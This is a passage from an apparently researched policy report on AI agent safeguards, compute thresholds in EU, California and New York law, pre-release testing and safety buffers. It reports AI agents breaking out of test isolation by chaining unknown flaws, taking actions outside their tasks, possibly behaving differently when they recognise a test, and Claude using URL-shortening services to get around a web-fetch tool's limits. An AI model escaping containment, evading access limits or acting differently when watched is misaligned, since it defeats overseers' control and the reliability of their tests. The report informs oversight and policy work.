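The rates, 6 runs in 141,006 and 10 in 122, are not comparable because Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while AISI counted every action outside the task, including failed ones. Most of the 19 actions AISI counted came from one agent's sustained effort. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, because all three organisations had switched off safeguards that released models normally have, in order to measure what the models could do without them.

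### Useful work and limits on access

The abilities that caused these incidents also make agents useful. One consultant told Goldman that his agent had arranged for a dry cleaner to collect his clothes. It agreed a time by email, watched the doorbell camera to confirm the collection, and told him when it was done.

These advances also help people who defend computer systems. Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer, described agents that investigate security alerts instead of passing thousands of them on to staff. The agents look up known threats, compare patterns of behaviour and discard false alarms before deciding whether a person needs to see the case. This requires tools and a lot of context. Letting agents make these decisions is also risky, since a wrong one can lock out customers or let in an intruder.

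Developers can lower these risks without changing the model. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it. Using ChatGPT's scaffold and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) could cut the rate of attacks more than 100-fold. Anthropic states that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. Both companies were assessing their own products.

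Safeguards also help against misleading text. The figures below are for browser agents, with the same model in both columns.

| Model | Successful attacks without safeguards | With safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | VentureBeat |

The higher starting rate for Opus 4.8 does not mean that it is easier to mislead, because the rates come from different tests.

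The simplest measure is to give an agent fewer permissions. If Yue's agent had been able to read her inbox but not delete anything, losing the instruction would have done no harm. A scaffold can also hold certain tool calls until the user approves them. Summarizing the context can't remove this rule, because it is part of the program.

Such limits make an agent less useful. A person who has to approve all 300 actions in a task saves little time and will probably stop reading the requests. Asking only about actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, might reduce the number of approvals to five or ten. For a similar reason, AISI is adding finer network controls to its tests, which will let agents download the tools they need without unrestricted internet access.

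Limits on access are only as reliable as the software that enforces them. OpenAI had tested the isolation around its agents and believed it was sound. The agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in a service that OpenAI had let them access so they could install software.

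## What compute thresholds and pre-release tests catch and miss

Permissions and isolation limit what an agent can do while it runs. Laws on advanced AI apply earlier, and most of them use training compute to decide which models need a risk assessment. Developers then test those models before release. Efficiency advances mainly weaken the thresholds. New tools and longer context windows can make both the thresholds and the test results misleading.

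### The thresholds in current law

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". They have to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attackers. Under *Article 51* (European Commission, official text as of July 2026), a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

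Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers count the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, even data they later discard. They can leave out evaluations, failed research experiments and the training of separate reward models. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

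A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it changes the model significantly. The rough criterion is that the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission expects this only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

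For the largest models, this means a company could modify a 10<sup>26</sup>-FLOP model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, three times the amount that puts a new model in the systemic-risk class, and still not meet the criterion. If the company did not know how much compute was used to train the original model, however, it would meet the criterion at about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

California's threshold is ten times the EU's. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting those the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The law covers developers who have used, or intend to use, that much compute themselves, so a small company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is probably exempt. Covered developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue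 must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

New York's RAISE Act now has nearly the same definition. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the law in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the original version, which required 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a compute cost above $100 million, but also covered models distilled from one that met both tests. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the cost test and the distillation rule.

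### How efficiency gains erode a fixed threshold

A capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today will fall below the EU's threshold once efficiency has improved more than tenfold.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time until 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is enough | Compute needed after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
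| 10-fold | 1 year | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |

If the compute required fell 10-fold a year, the capability would end up needing less than even the 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP that the Commission uses as a rough criterion for calling a model general-purpose. The requirement may fall more slowly than the table suggests, because rates measured on the largest models can overstate how much compute smaller developers save.

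The EU also faces pressure to raise its threshold, although the points above might suggest lowering it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

A single compute threshold cannot both track the most advanced models, which requires raising it, and keep covering a particular dangerous capability, which requires lowering it. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to change over time. A threshold meant to identify such models should rise with the largest training runs, which had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by early 2026. But a model that can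 break into a hospital's computers is equally dangerous whether or not better models exist. To keep covering that capability, the threshold would have to fall about threefold a year, and it would soon apply to many ordinary models.

Some savings do not affect whether a model crosses a FLOP threshold. Cheaper chips lower the price of a training run without changing the number of operations. The Commission counts every operation equally regardless of precision, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers saves money but leaves the total the same. Such savings would have weakened New York's original cost test, because the law would not have covered a 10<sup>26</sup>-FLOP model once its compute cost fell below $100 million.

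Dropping the rule on distillation had the opposite effect. Training a 32-billion-weight model on 4 billion tokens of a larger model's answers takes about 6 · 32 × 10<sup>9</sup> · 4 × 10<sup>9</sup>, or 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. This is less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold, and the Commission's guidelines do not require developers to count the compute used to train the larger model. A distilled model can therefore stay far below the threshold while doing nearly as well on some tests as a model above it.

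### Tools, context and reinforcement learning

A model pre-trained with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is below the EU's threshold. Fine-tuning it to call tools might add 0.1% to its training compute, as it did for Toolformer, and connecting it to a browser adds none. The model can then act on websites, but its training compute has barely changed.

Reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of the counted compute. If it uses 3.75% as much compute as pre-training, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the total rises only to 8.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. At ten times that share, the total reaches 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and crosses the threshold. A different company that added the same 37.5% would pass the one-third criterion and become a provider. The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications met this criterion and that it had set it mainly for future ones.

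Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts. The Commission does not explicitly mention these attempts, but its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That rule and the one on discarded synthetic data suggest that failed attempts count too. The American definitions include reinforcement learning but don't specify which parts of it count.

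Estimates of training compute can undercount training on long texts. For some models, the Commission accepts the estimate 6 · P · D, where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. This formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention. For the 70-billion-weight example with full attention, it would give about a tenth of the compute actually used to train on texts of a million tokens. The total is usually off by much less, because developers tend to use such long texts only for the last part of training. Developers are also supposed to choose an estimate they believe is accurate to within 30%.

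The table applies the rules to four invented cases.

| Change | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A new architecture matches a 10<sup>26</sup>-FLOP model with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | no presumption of systemic risk, but the Commission can designate the model | below the threshold |
| The developer of a covered model gives it a browser | the duty to assess risks continues | in California, a new report if the developer considers the model substantially modified |
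| Another company trains a covered model to use tools, with 4% of its compute | the company normally does not become a provider of the model | the company is probably not a frontier developer |
| A developer adds reinforcement learning worth 40% of pre-training compute | counts toward the threshold | counts toward the threshold |

In the third case, the company may still have duties under the EU's separate rules for AI systems, which depend largely on how people use the system. Those rules do not require the company to repeat the model-level risk assessment.

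### The case for using compute anyway

If a law were based only on capabilities, nobody would know whether it applied to a model until the model had been tested. Developers can estimate training compute much earlier because they plan large runs in advance. The Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The estimate also combines the size of the model and the amount of data in a single number.

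A compute threshold is also fairly hard to evade. A developer that halves its training run to stay below the threshold normally gets a worse model, with distillation the main exception. A capability test is easier to evade, because a developer can make its model look weak by using a poor prompt.

Pilz and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities also tend to appear first at the developers that spend the most. A high threshold can catch that first appearance without burdening small companies, even if it misses the cheaper copies that follow. California's legislature accepted this trade-off in SB 53, stating that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future and might call for further legislation.

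In the EU, the threshold is a first filter. A provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite its training compute, but it must supply the evidence and can't rely on planned safeguards. The Commission strongly advises providers to include the expected tool use and context length in this argument. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that the AI Act recognises that autonomy and access to tools influence systemic risk.

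This evidence is therefore part of the normal procedure when the provider of a model above the threshold wants it removed from the class. For a model below the threshold, tools and context length matter only if the Commission decides to examine it. If a new scaffold makes a small model dangerous, someone has to notice the model before the Commission can examine it.

Both the EU and California have ways to update their rules. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the thresholds and add benchmarks when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make this necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year and says work on the criteria for systemic risk has been set aside. If the Commission keeps to that order,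 it will adjust the threshold before it improves the criteria it could use to identify systemic-risk models that fall below it.

An earlier draft of California's bill let the attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers replaced this power with a yearly report recommending changes to the legislature, first due by January 2027. The state's technology department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favour compute thresholds over capability tests.

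### Whether compute caps would slow better algorithms

Researchers need compute to find better algorithms, so a strict limit on compute might also slow the erosion of thresholds. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how strict the limit would have to be. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then estimated from the original papers how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

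| Innovation | Operations in the experiments | Hardware speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 85 |
| FlashAttention | 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, a method for training across many chips | negligible | 50,000 |

Barnett found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if nobody could use more operations than it took to train GPT-2. A limit of eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 8,000 trillion FLOP per second, would also have allowed about half. The transformer and FlashAttention fit within the hardware limit, but ZeRO does not. Its developers needed hardly any operations, but they had to test it on many chips because it is designed to run across many chips.

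A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations. Several of these do the same calculation faster, so researchers could check the result without training a whole model.

The study counts only the experiments in the published papers, leaving out failed attempts and later work that confirmed a method at larger scale, so the real research took more compute. But Barnett thinks his method overstates the effect of caps, because researchers under a cap would have used their compute more carefully. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the compute required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the median requirement will be 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 2028, and a cap at that level could slow progress even though it would be far below the compute used for the largest models of 2025.

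Innovations contribute unequally to progress, so half of them need not account for half of it. The transformer alone accounts for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues calculated, and its inventors used one machine with eight chips that were far slower than H100s. A compute cap that also applied to finished models would not have prevented the transformer's invention, but would have made it much less valuable, because most of that gain appears only in large training runs.

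Barnett left out post-training, where experiments may take even less compute. Toolformer's fine-tuning took less compute than the experiments for the original transformer, though it needed an existing model. This suggests that caps on research compute would do little to stop new methods for tool use as long as researchers can download good base models. Barnett concludes that caps would need to be combined with other measures, such as legal frameworks, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

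### Why a test result is a lower bound

A model that fails a test with one prompt, scaffold, context limit and number of attempts may later pass with a better setup. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points between two scaffolds, with the same weights. If the test had measured a dangerous ability, a tester with only the weaker scaffold would have greatly underestimated the model.

Testers reduce this error through elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance. For a test of cyberattacks, this could mean giving the model a good scaffold, the usual hacking tools, a large token budget and many attempts, and fine-tuning it so that it doesn't refuse. Testers aim to match what a skilled attacker could do, including with a stolen or downloaded copy. AISI and OpenAI had switched off safeguards for this reason in the tests that led to the incidents of 2026, so good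 elicitation also makes testing more dangerous.

Even the best elicitation can use only techniques that exist at the time of testing, so a tester in early 2022 could not have used the scaffolds of 2023. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes.

### Safety buffers

A safety buffer makes up for this by requiring precautions before a model reaches the dangerous level. Suppose precautions are necessary once a model scores 50% on a test of some dangerous ability, and scores rise by 15 points with each tenfold increase in effective compute. The developer tests again after every fourfold increase, so scores can rise by up to 9 points between tests. It also expects post-training enhancements to be equivalent to a 3-fold increase in effective compute per year, or about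 1.7-fold in six months, adding another 3.6 points. It should therefore take precautions when a model scores about 37%. The buffer is a factor of 4 × 1.7, or about 7, in effective compute.

An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety rules, called for a full new assessment when effective compute had grown fourfold since the last one, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other enhancements had accumulated. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate without enhancements, the compute trigger comes after about six months. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, it comes after a little over four. The enhancement trigger covers a model whose prompts, tools and scaffolds keep improving without further pre-training.

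Such a buffer works for gradual improvement but is much less useful for a capability the model could not show in the test. A model without network access scores 0% at breaking into a live network, and its earlier scores, also 0%, provide no trend from which to calculate a margin. If its developer connects it to the internet a week after the test, six months is far too long to wait to test it again. The developer would have to include network access in the original test or retest the model before granting that access.

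Released weights need a larger buffer. A company that serves its own model can withdraw a tool or add a safeguard after a bad result, but no one can recall weights that people have already downloaded. So the buffer has to cover every scaffold anyone may build for as long as the model is in use.

### What triggers a new assessment now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and its regular assessments now largely follow the calendar. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) states that the company publishes risk reports every three to six months, in addition to a system card (a description of a model and its test results) with each release. The August report also covers unreleased models and describes a review before Anthropic starts using a model internally. Such a review is important because some of the break-ins in OpenAI's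 and Anthropic's tests involved unreleased models.

A fixed schedule catches improvements that accumulate without a new model, but a change made just after one report may not be covered for months. Anthropic's policy is also less binding than before. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the new version as a plan of action based mainly on trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

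California law requires a developer to publish a new transparency report before it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. A large developer must also include a summary of its risk assessments in the report. Large developers define in their own frameworks what counts as a substantial modification, so one could count the addition of a browser tool while another counts only further training. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

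The EU's approach is broader. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of pre-training as part of that model's lifecycle, and expects risk assessment to continue throughout. It suggests more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Giving a model access to payments or to a company's internal network seems like a key decision, but the Commission's guidelines do not list tools or permissions as triggers.

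AISI proposes testing when risk is likely to rise, for example when a model passes the previous best performance during training or after release. For agents, it would also be sensible to test when they first get access to the internet, the ability to run code, a much longer context window or permission to act without approval. Developers know about these changes in advance, so they could test the new version before users get it.

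A list of approved tools may understate what an agent can reach. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had used URL-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. The known cases had minimal impact, but retesting only when the list of tools changed would not have caught them, because nobody had given Claude a new tool.
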